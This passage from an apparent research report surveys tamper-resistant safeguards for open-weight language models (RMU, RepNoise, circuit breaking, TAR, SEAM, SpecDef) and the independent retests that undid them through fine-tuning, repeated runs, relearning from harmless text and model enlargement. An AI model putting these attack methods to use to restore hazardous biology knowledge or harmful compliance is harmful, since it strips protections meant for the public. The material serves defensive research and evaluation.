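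A proxy can mislead in either direction. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on WMDP, the wider benchmark that includes WMDP-bio, is sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model has unlearned the hazardous material. A model might lose the ability to choose the right option but keep the knowledge, which would make a safeguard look stronger than it is. A model might also regain textbook facts after brief fine-tuning but still be unable to guide anyone through a laboratory procedure, which would make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

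Different proxies also disagree. Hossain and colleagues mainly use StrongREJECT, which scores how compliant, specific and convincing a model's answers to harmful requests are. After tampering, increases in its scores correlated with increases on three other safety tests at 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the two largest protected models reached the unprotected models' error on medical papers early in the attack, but when the attack ended they were still worse at medical exam questions than models protected by filtering alone. Whether and when the safeguard counts as broken therefore depends on which test is used.

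### How the cost changes with time

A price in dollars also needs a date, because it can fall over time. A forum essay on open-weight safeguards and biological risk calculates how quickly, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year. Together, these would lower the price by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

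Over three years, costs fall by a factor of about 2.7 (1.4³) if only hardware improves, and about 74 (4.2³) at the combined rate. If a developer wants the cost of breaking a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years, long enough to prepare other defences, breaking it would have to cost about $27,000 today at the slower rate and about $740,000 at the faster one.

The faster rate is a doubtful forecast for any particular safeguard. Epoch AI's figure for algorithms concerns the computing needed to reach a given performance, usually with a new model. A released model does not change, so tampering with it gets cheaper at that rate only if fine-tuning methods improve equally fast. The essay itself cautions that algorithmic progress comes in jumps, so any smooth extrapolation is unreliable.

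The rate of 4.2 times a year fits better with the essay's other claim, that the cost of training from scratch sets a ceiling on tamper resistance. Nobody would pay more to break a safeguard than to train an equivalent model without one. The essay's example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences at an estimated cost of $10 million. At that rate, the cost would fall below $100,000 in a little over three years and below $10,000 in about five. With hardware progress alone, it would take almost 14 years to reach $100,000. The real ceiling may be lower, because training from scratch covers much material that a misuser does not need. However, these figures cover only computing. Training from scratch also requires data and expertise, and *Immunization* assumes that most attackers cannot do it at all.

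### How the cost changes with size

Most of the safeguards that researchers have tested were on small models, while the greatest danger probably lies in large ones. The essay links the two with a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the known cost of breaking a safeguard on a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost on a model with N parameters, and k sets how fast the cost grows. The essay uses a C₀ of about $200 and an N₀ of 7 billion, based on its estimate for undoing one case of data filtering.

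| k | Cost at 70 billion parameters | Cost at 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about $630 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |

Only the last entry in the table exceeds $740,000, and all the others are $27,000 or less. A safeguard therefore has to either start out much stronger or become disproportionately harder to break as models grow.

If the attack took the same number of tokens at every model size, k would be about 1, because each token takes about ten times as much computing on a model ten times the size. For k to exceed 1, larger models must need more tokens. The essay suggests that they need fewer, because they learn more from each example and may be able to reconstruct missing knowledge from related material.

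When the essay appeared, its author knew of no published measurements of k. Glarou and Jaggi's experiments now allow a rough estimate. With filtering alone, the number of tokens fell slightly as the models grew ninefold, which gives a k of about 0.9 in terms of computing operations. With the added training against medical text, k is about 1.8. That is encouraging for the second method, but the largest model had only about a billion parameters, and Glarou and Jaggi used a milder version of the method on it than on the others. Applying the estimate to a model with 700 billion parameters also means extrapolating almost 700-fold in size, and from medicine to weapons.

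The starting cost is also uncertain. The $200 is an estimate of computing costs for a test whose benchmark, according to the essay, was only a stand-in for dangerous ability. If the true figure were $2,000, every entry in the table would be ten times higher. The $10,000 threshold is an assumption about who the attackers are. According to the essay, that price probably would not deter anyone who can already pay for the laboratory work that a biological weapon requires.

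## Safeguards trained into a finished model

Ordinary refusal training does little to raise the conversion cost. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, through the company's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Several groups have tried to develop additional pre-release training that would cost much more to undo. Some of their methods disrupt the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Others simulate attacks during training, or prepare the model so that harmful training ruins it. Unless otherwise noted, the results below come from each method's inventors, and later tests undercut many of them.

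### RMU

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) corrupts the activations for hazardous text at one layer so that later layers can't use them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with the WMDP test, whose 3,668 questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security.

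The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and collects two sets of text, one close to the hazardous subject and one of ordinary material. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that scores the model at each step:

L = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the model's activations at token t during training, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's activations at the same token. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets the size of the corrupted activations, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations at every hazardous token towards the same large, meaningless vector. The second penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text.

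Li and colleagues used a method called RMU to remove biology and computer security knowledge from three models. One of them, Yi-34B, fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. On a smaller model, RMU reduced biology accuracy to 31.2% and lowered the MMLU score by one point, while the best of three rival methods left biology accuracy at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

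They also tested whether the model still held knowledge it no longer expressed. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read answers from the activations, did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreak prompts got answers out of the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500. That search used just one question from each subject, so it is weak evidence.

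RMU greatly reduced accuracy in the neighbouring fields of virology and computer security, which the MMLU average does not show. The loss extended to introductory material that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues suggested giving approved users the original model. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, whose developers can apply it just before deployment. They did not intend it to survive fine-tuning by an attacker, and they left relearning in open-weight models to future work. Because the training changed only three layers, they conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

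### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, set out to protect models whose weights an attacker already has. Earlier research had suggested that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and merely routes around them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings them back. RepNoise therefore tries to remove the information about harmful text from the activations at every layer. Its loss has three parts:

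L = L_harmless + α × D(Z, noise) − β × L_harmful

L_harmless is the model's error in predicting harmless text, which training keeps low. L_harmful is its error in predicting harmful answers. The minus sign means training raises this error. D measures how much Z, the activations for harmful text, differs from random noise.

The middle term is what distinguishes RepNoise from simply training a model to be bad at harmful answers. A model can become bad at them while its activations still carry plenty of information about the request, and fine-tuning can then quickly rebuild the answers from that information. The noise term rests on a result called the data processing inequality:

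I(Y; X) ≤ I(Z; X)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. X is the input, Z the activations and Y the output. Since the output depends on the input only through the activations, it cannot carry more information about the input than they do. If the activations were pure noise, the output would be unrelated to the input.

Rosati and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7b-chat with six fine-tuning attacks of different strengths. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

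| Model | Before the attacks | Range after the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.74 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

Extra refusal training gave no protection, and leaving out the noise term gave some protection only against weaker attacks.

A high score on this measure does not show that an attack has recovered dangerous knowledge. As a control, Rosati and colleagues put a network with random weights, which contained no knowledge to recover, through the same fine-tuning. It scored as high as 0.86 because it had learned to mimic the harmful examples. RepNoise's low scores are more informative, because they mean the attacks failed to produce even an imitation. However, the defence and the attacks drew on the same collection of harmful questions, and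 Rosati and colleagues claimed protection only against attacks with data of that kind.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, also alters the activations for harmful requests. In the form known as Representation Rerouting, training makes these activations orthogonal (at right angles) to what they were in the original model:

cos(h(x), h₀(x)) ≈ 0

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. RMU moves the activations for all hazardous text toward one chosen vector, whereas circuit breaking only requires the activations to leave their original direction.

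*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) compared circuit breaking with its own method. Before any tampering, the circuit-broken model resisted jailbreaks well and conversed almost as well as the ordinary refusal-trained model, scoring 8.0 on a standard test against 8.1. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, against 72.5% for the ordinary model. RepNoise did little better, at 74.5%, though it was tested on an older model. These scores come from a paper that introduces a competing method, but they fit the earlier point that a model that resists hostile prompts may stop doing so once its weights are changed.

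### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a two-phase method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In the first phase, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. To restrict hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to map each token of hazardous text to its own random vector, an approach close to RMU.

The second phase rehearses attacks. Each round goes as follows:

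1. The developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points during this simulated attack, the developer measures how well the safeguard is holding up on a separate batch of hazardous text.
3. The developer works out which change to the weights would have helped the safeguard survive, and applies it to the model as it was before the attack.
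4. The same update includes a correction that preserves ordinary ability.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds for each hazardous subject. In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

E averages over the simulated attacks, and attack(θ) is the model after one of them. L_TR is large when the safeguard has failed, so the first term rewards weights that remain safe after an attack. L_retain combines the error on ordinary text with a measure of how far the activations have drifted from their values after the first phase. The two λ values set how much each goal counts.

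In the third step, TAR approximates the ideal change to the starting weights by treating the attack as a fixed shift, so that moving the starting point moves the end point by the same amount. Finding the change exactly would require tracing the effect of billions of starting weights through every step of the attack. The approximation makes the method feasible for a model with eight billion parameters.

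The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. An earlier method by Henderson and colleagues made the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply at the start of the attack but soon fell, delaying the attacker only briefly. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximised entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. This kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, L_TR rewards a model that is still more likely to refuse than comply after the attack.

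### TAR's original results

The first version of the paper, posted in August 2024, tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 28 attacks, many unlike those used in training. Most attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. In the table, general ability is accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the hazard. The last two columns show accuracy on WMDP.

| Subject | Model | General ability | Hazardous knowledge before attacks | Average after attacks |
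|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Unprotected | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 57.7% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Chemistry | Unprotected | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 44.6% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 57.9% | 29.2% | 27.6% |
| Computer security | Unprotected | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Computer security | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 39.9% |
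| Computer security | TAR | 55.8% | 26.3% | 29.5% |

The biology rows are the most informative because the unprotected model knew much less about the other two subjects. RMU and TAR both brought biology accuracy close to guessing before any attack, but only TAR kept it there on average after the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and called tamper resistance "a tractable problem". They acknowledged that TAR did not withstand parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra parameters instead of all the weights.

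The researchers described the loss of general ability as modest. The biology safeguard lowered general ability scores by 12.4 percentage points, but since guessing scores 25%, the model lost nearly 30% of its margin over guessing. In a later test, raising λ₁, the weight on resistance, from 1 to 4 cut accuracy after attacks by 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also cut general ability by 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

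TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After five attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3, a large loss for a safeguard that still failed most of the time.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) had scaled back their claims by the time the paper appeared at the ICLR conference. They reported 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps, and claimed resistance to "hundreds of steps". Since the earlier version, outside researchers had found that the result at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training examples. In the ICLR version, biology accuracy after attacks averaged 35.2%, and the loss of general ability averaged 10.6 points across the three subjects.

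Despite this good average, the safeguard failed against some attacks. One of the 26 attacks raised biology accuracy to 68%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%, and five others raised it above 50%. If any of these attacks requires few resources, F may stay high.

Tamirisa and colleagues hoped to close such gaps by rehearsing more attacks during training. They had already added one attack that broke an earlier version, which cut biology accuracy after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7% and lowered the average over all attacks by almost ten points. They also found that rehearsing longer attacks made the resistance last longer, so a developer can gain some protection by using more computing power. But both remedies require the developer to anticipate roughly what attackers will do, and attackers can study the released weights for as long as they like.

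Honest users could still adapt the protected model. Fine-tuning it on economics texts raised its accuracy in that subject by five points, while its accuracy on hazardous topics stayed near chance. But when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model also lost much of its general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues considered this acceptable because preserving that ability is the attacker's problem. However, honest users' models could suffer the same damage if hazardous text slipped into their data.

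### SEAM and self-destruction

Wang and colleagues designed SEAM to make weak attacks fail and to deliberately ruin the model under strong ones. SEAM builds on the self-destructing models that Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2023, and applies the idea to large language models through their gradients.

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful examples and g_benign the one for ordinary examples. If an attacker takes a small training step of size η on harmful examples, the error on ordinary text changes by about

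−η × ‖g_harm‖ × ‖g_benign‖ × cos(g_harm, g_benign)

When the cosine is positive, the attack also improves the model's ordinary performance. At zero it has no immediate effect, and when the cosine is negative, every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine as negative as possible, as part of this loss:

L = −L_harm + α × L_refuse + β × cos(g_harm, g_benign)

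Training raises L_harm, the error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to bring it back down, and each step damages the model. L_refuse is the error in producing refusals to harmful requests, and keeping it low preserves the model's usefulness. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of L_harm so that this term does not wreck the model during training.

To reduce the cosine, the developer needs to know how the gradients change as the weights change. A full table would have one entry for every pair of weights, or about 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the gradients at two slightly different sets of weights and use the difference as an estimate. SEAM training still takes about three times as long as the same training without the cosine term.

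On Llama-2-7b, the average score over four general tests barely changed, from 51.6% to 50.8%. After the strongest attack it fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Without the cosine term, attacks left general ability largely intact, so this term causes the self-destruction. Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10% while its general score stayed above 30%, and they reported that no attack in their main series produced such a model.

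SEAM was less effective in two further tests. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained it on seven categories of harm and attacked it with data from seven others. The mildest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the unprotected model, and left the general score at 49.7%. This counts as a compromise by their own definition. In the second test, the attack data was mostly harmless. Harmfulness reached 9.5%, half a percentage point below the threshold for a compromise, and the attack did not trigger the trap, so the model lost no general ability.

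Wang and colleagues also use gradients to explain why RepNoise weakens under heavier attacks. RepNoise scatters the gradients for harmful examples, but they still overlap with those for ordinary examples, so with enough examples they add up to a direction that makes the model harmful without ruining it. SEAM separates the two sets of gradients more thoroughly. But its loss makes them oppose each other only at the released weights, and the gradients change as soon as an attacker alters those weights. Despite its faults, TAR checks the model at later points in the attack.

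Wang and colleagues did not test SEAM against attacks designed to learn one harmful task while preserving general ability, which a well-informed attacker would attempt. They also did not test it on very large models. They report that a ruined model is extremely hard to restore, but an attacker can go back to the original download.

Self-destruction can also mislead evaluators, who may take a model that their own attack has ruined as evidence that the original poses little danger.

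### What the successors change

More recent methods mostly fix one weakness in an older design. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) presents SRMU, a successor to RMU. RMU disturbs activations regardless of which features they encode, although hazardous and harmless knowledge often share features. SRMU takes those features into account when choosing what to change. If this works, it should preserve more of the virology and computer security knowledge that RMU damaged, but greater precision does not by itself make the change harder to reverse.

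StableUN, another unlearning method from 2025, targets relearning more directly. It perturbs the model during training to find weights at which small changes make little difference, so that an attacker's first steps restore less of the unlearned knowledge.

CTRAP and SDD, from the same year as SEAM, also aim to leave the attacker with a useless model, but their objectives concern the model's output, while SEAM's concerns opposing gradients. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to produce fixed, repetitive output after that step. SDD makes high-quality answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning.

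Token Buncher, by Feng and colleagues (2026), extends self-destruction to attacks that use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for harmful answers it produces itself. The earlier defenses RepNoise, TAR and SEAM were all built to resist attackers who train a model to imitate harmful examples. Their claims were narrow, since a model that withstands every attack of that kind might still fail against reinforcement learning.

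AsFT, by Yang and colleagues (2026), keeps a model within a narrow region of safe weights while someone fine-tunes it. This could suit a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. It seems less likely to restrain someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person controls the fine-tuning software.

DETER, the 2026 method by Glarou and Jaggi, moves part of the defence into pre-training, so it is only partly a safeguard for a finished model.

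### Knowledge learned first and suppressed later

Every safeguard added to a finished model starts from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. RMU and circuit breaking redirect the activations, RepNoise tries to erase the information in them, and TAR and SEAM arrange the weights so that harmful training goes badly. An attacker does not have to teach such a model biology from the beginning, and may only need to find a change to the weights that makes the old knowledge usable again. Casper and colleagues stress that knowledge is difficult to remove, which suggests that much of it remains in the model.

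These methods all start from a finished model, which may give them a common weakness. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that several defences of this type become less effective as the share of harmful data rises, and suggests that they may face similar limits against attackers who adapt to them. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data would force an attacker to supply the knowledge as well as the training.

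Because RMU, TAR and SEAM are applied to a finished model, the developer can keep the earlier version, which evaluators can test without having to defeat the safeguard. As with a helpful-only model, a leak of that version would give misusers a more capable model than the public one if the safeguard had reduced general ability.

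## What happened when those safeguards were retested

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. By December, Qi and colleagues had undone the safeguard by rerunning some of the published attacks on the released model, and they had done the same to RepNoise. Their attacks stayed mostly within the threat models described in the two original papers.

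### The same attack, five times over

Fine-tuning results normally vary between runs because the software shuffles the training examples, and each order leads to slightly different weights. The RepNoise code kept the order fixed, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues let the order vary and ran each attack five times. The scores published in the RepNoise paper fell within the range of these runs, but at two attack strengths, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the ordinary Llama-2 model.

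They also repeated three of the published attacks on TAR's biology safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts with each attack reached more than 60%. Guessing scores 25%, and the unprotected model scores about 70%.

An attacker needs only one successful run, and one who can afford a single run can usually afford five. A safeguard that holds in four runs out of five raises the expected price of an attack about fivefold, which is little protection when a run costs tens of dollars.

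Changing the training software also made the attacks on both defences more reliable, and left the protected RepNoise model as vulnerable as the unprotected one. Qi and colleagues also retested an early version of TAR without changing its weights. When they put the test questions in the model's usual chat format and had people, and separately GPT-4o, pick out the answers from the full replies, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%.

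Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and they released a corrected model. It no longer had this weakness, but it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test in the original paper, was about 11 points below the unprotected model's. Its score fell from 74% to 5% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and from 55% to 21% on a programming test. MMLU is multiple choice, which may be why its score didn't reflect most of this damage. The corrected model also complied with more harmful requests outside biology than the original did, so the safeguard had partly weakened the older refusal training.

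Qi and colleagues also object to how the original paper averaged its results. Of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard, 20 were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with the same data, and only two were the kind that Tamirisa and colleagues already knew could defeat TAR. If two attacks restored accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 28%, the average would be 31%, which looks like near-total protection even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

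### Unlearned knowledge that came back

If a model has lost a body of knowledge, training it on text that doesn't contain that knowledge should not restore it. Qi and colleagues tested this on both defences. The RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions after training on a small set of harmless examples. The TAR model largely recovered its accuracy on hazardous biology after training on text that Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen as material the model should keep.

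The RepNoise result is weaker evidence because answering harmful questions depends on willingness as well as knowledge. The TAR test examined knowledge directly, and Qi and colleagues considered its training text irrelevant to biological weapons. It is hard to see how a model could relearn so much from such text, so it more likely had the knowledge all along. Li and colleagues had suspected the same of models treated with their own method, RMU.

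An attacker who can restore the knowledge with harmless text needs less effort to convert the model, because they can skip collecting hazardous text. Collecting it could be the hardest part of an attack for someone without scientific training.

Qi and colleagues found that some attacks on TAR remained unreliable, and they concede that tamper-resistant safeguards may still make attacks harder in some cases. They would also consider it progress if a safeguard only prevented honest users from weakening a model by accident, provided its developers claimed no more than that.

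### Eight methods undone in sixteen steps

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods for suppressing hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried to recover that knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model. For four of the methods, the table gives the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and its conversation score out of 10.

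| Method | Before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing, and the model conversed nearly as well as before. Prompts recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, but tampering recovered most of it, so an evaluator who tried only prompts would have wrongly judged the safeguard excellent. No fine-tuning attack in the study lasted more than 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

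TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks gained more than ten points against it. But the protected model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues were not impressed by its resistance.

This result seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who broke TAR, probably because their attacks ran for longer, up to 1,000 steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, later counted how many steps it took to bring several protected models back to 60% on the biology questions. At four of five attack strengths, this took an average of 66 to 126 steps for TAR, compared with about 23 to 40 for RMU, RepNoise and circuit breaking. At the mildest strength, the TAR model did not get back to 60% within the 510 steps of the test. TAR does delay an attacker, typically by a factor of two to four, but the attacker can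 avoid the mildest strength and use one that works.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help evaluators anticipate prompts that nobody has thought of yet. For 64 of 65 versions of the model, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, this held for 60 of the 65. Tampering therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract, which is useful for closed models too. But all 65 versions came from the same original model, and others may behave differently.

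### Forty tries at every attack

A defence can also look strong because its testers configured the attack poorly, so *TamperBench* tries 40 configurations of each of its nine kinds of tampering. Hossain and colleagues ran this search on 21 open-weight models, for a total of 7,560 trials.

Even when the loss of general ability was limited to 10%, all 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 out of 1. They included five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Hossain and colleagues obtained from the defences' developers so that faulty reimplementation could not explain the results. Unprotected models of similar size reached 0.86 to 0.90.

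The StrongREJECT score measures how compliant, specific and convincing the answers are, not whether they are correct. A 600-million-parameter model can score highly and still be useless to anyone planning an attack, so the result is evidence about how durable refusals are rather than how much harm these models could do.

The limit matters because, without it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. But the limit compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack, so it excludes any damage the defence had already done. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, more than any other defence. But TAR had also lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR may therefore appear resistant partly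 because the model was too damaged to write a convincing reply to any prompt.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four of the seven, including SDD, came within 0.04 of the unprotected model's average harmfulness on two of the three models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, but average harmfulness after the attacks was at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

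Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tried a shorter attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They also tuned two of the defences against it. One of them, Booster, then cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on one of the Llama models. Against the full attack, neither defence kept any model below 0.82. This protection is useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service and screens its customers' data, but it does little against someone who has the weights and can choose how much of the data is harmful.

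The 21 models each had at most about eight billion parameters. In a separate, smaller trial using the same kind of attack on both models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the eight-billion-parameter version scored 0.83, so larger models don't seem to retain their refusals any better. *TamperBench* tested refusals but not safeguards that try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

### What happens when the attacker keeps going

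Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied each of six defences, including SDD and CTRAP, to four models and trained every protected model on the same harmful examples at three strengths for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale that *TamperBench* uses. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest strength, the six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

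One combination of defence and model held, with VAA keeping harmfulness on Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But the protected Zephyr was much less capable from the start, scoring 42.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. In some other runs, harmfulness rose but general ability fell, so the attacker got a worse model. For example, VAA on Qwen3-8B ended one run with a general score of 25.5%, down from 45.5%. Such cases count in the defence's favour, but a test of harmfulness alone would miss the loss of ability.

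Zloczower and colleagues trace the failures to how developers build these defences. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each prepares the model for a limited attacker. The developer may protect the region close to the released weights, scramble the activations for known harmful text, train the model against a short simulated attack, or make harmful training conflict with the model's ordinary abilities. Once the weights are public, enough further training will move the model out of the condition the developer prepared for.

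Their experiments support this explanation without proving it. They ran each attack once, with one dataset, and tested only six of the 15 defences. Their attack was also limited in length, so they cannot say whether VAA would have kept protecting Zephyr against a longer one.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues compare these reports with other teams' findings and estimate that, under independent testing, the best defences resist around several hundred training steps.

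One figure counts steps and the other counts examples, which makes the gap look wider than it is. For instance, 300 steps with 32 examples each would come to 9,600 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which overstates the gap.

For TAR, though, both figures are in steps and the gap is real. Tamirisa and colleagues cut their claim from 5,000 steps to "hundreds", which is about what Casper and colleagues found for the field as a whole. Inventors sometimes find the failures themselves. Domenic Rosati led the work on RepNoise, and two years later Rosati's team listed it among ten earlier defences that all failed when the team varied the strength of the attack.

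Part of the gap arises innocently, because inventors use much of their limited computing budget to make the defence work, while a second team can use its whole budget on attacks and already knows what it is attacking. Real attackers are in the second team's position, so its figure is the better guide to the conversion cost. Several hundred training steps on an eight-billion-parameter model would cost very little, since even thousands may cost only tens of dollars.

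Even these figures apply only if an attacker has to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) both report that defences built to resist retraining can also fail against tampering that takes less effort. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues still regarded tamper resistance as one of the central unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models.

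### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Retests can only show that particular defences failed. In a 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues proved a more general result about defences that work by slowing harmful training.

Training resembles walking downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface bends sharply, a long stride overshoots, so the walker has to take many short ones. For the fastest method that uses only the slope, and for a simple bowl-shaped surface, the number of steps k that guarantees an error within ε of the minimum is

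k ≥ √(2L × ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε) − 1

L is a bound on how sharply the surface bends, θ₀ is the released weights, and θ\* is the weights the attacker wants. Increasing L a hundredfold increases the required number of steps about tenfold.

According to the formula, a defender can slow an attacker by increasing the distance between θ₀ and θ\* or by changing the curvature, L. Rosati and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model already lies close to the weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to move it away had failed. A third idea, trapping the attacker in a dip from which every direction leads uphill, does not look promising either, because bad dips of this kind are rare and hard to find, so changing the curvature is the remaining option.

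Their own method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. At a high enough setting, every attempt to retrain a protected Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology ruined the model. The protection barely changed the model's scores on general tests before any attack. But it blocks legitimate fine-tuning just as thoroughly, which would defeat much of the purpose of releasing the weights.

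Rosati and colleagues then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo SpecDef and every method like it. The proof assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that the fixed operations between its layers do not greatly amplify what passes through them. A defender can then raise the curvature without limit only through the weights themselves. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch their input. An attacker who makes the model roughly k times as large can reduce that factor to

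M^(1/k)

If the defender sets M at a million, doubling the size of the model reduces M to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. The defender can add zeros to M with little effort, but the attacker's effort grows only in proportion to the number of zeros.

In a test on a small model with 360 million parameters, making the protection 100 times stronger raised the enlargement the attacker needed from about four times to about ten, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Slowing down training can make an attack more expensive, but it cannot make a model secure against someone who understands the defence and can pay for the enlargement.

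The extra resources the attack needs might still matter. Rosati and colleagues expect them to deter attackers with little skill or money, though not a state. A tenfold increase is manageable for a small model, but for an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters it would require hardware that few people have. Nobody has tested the attack at that size.

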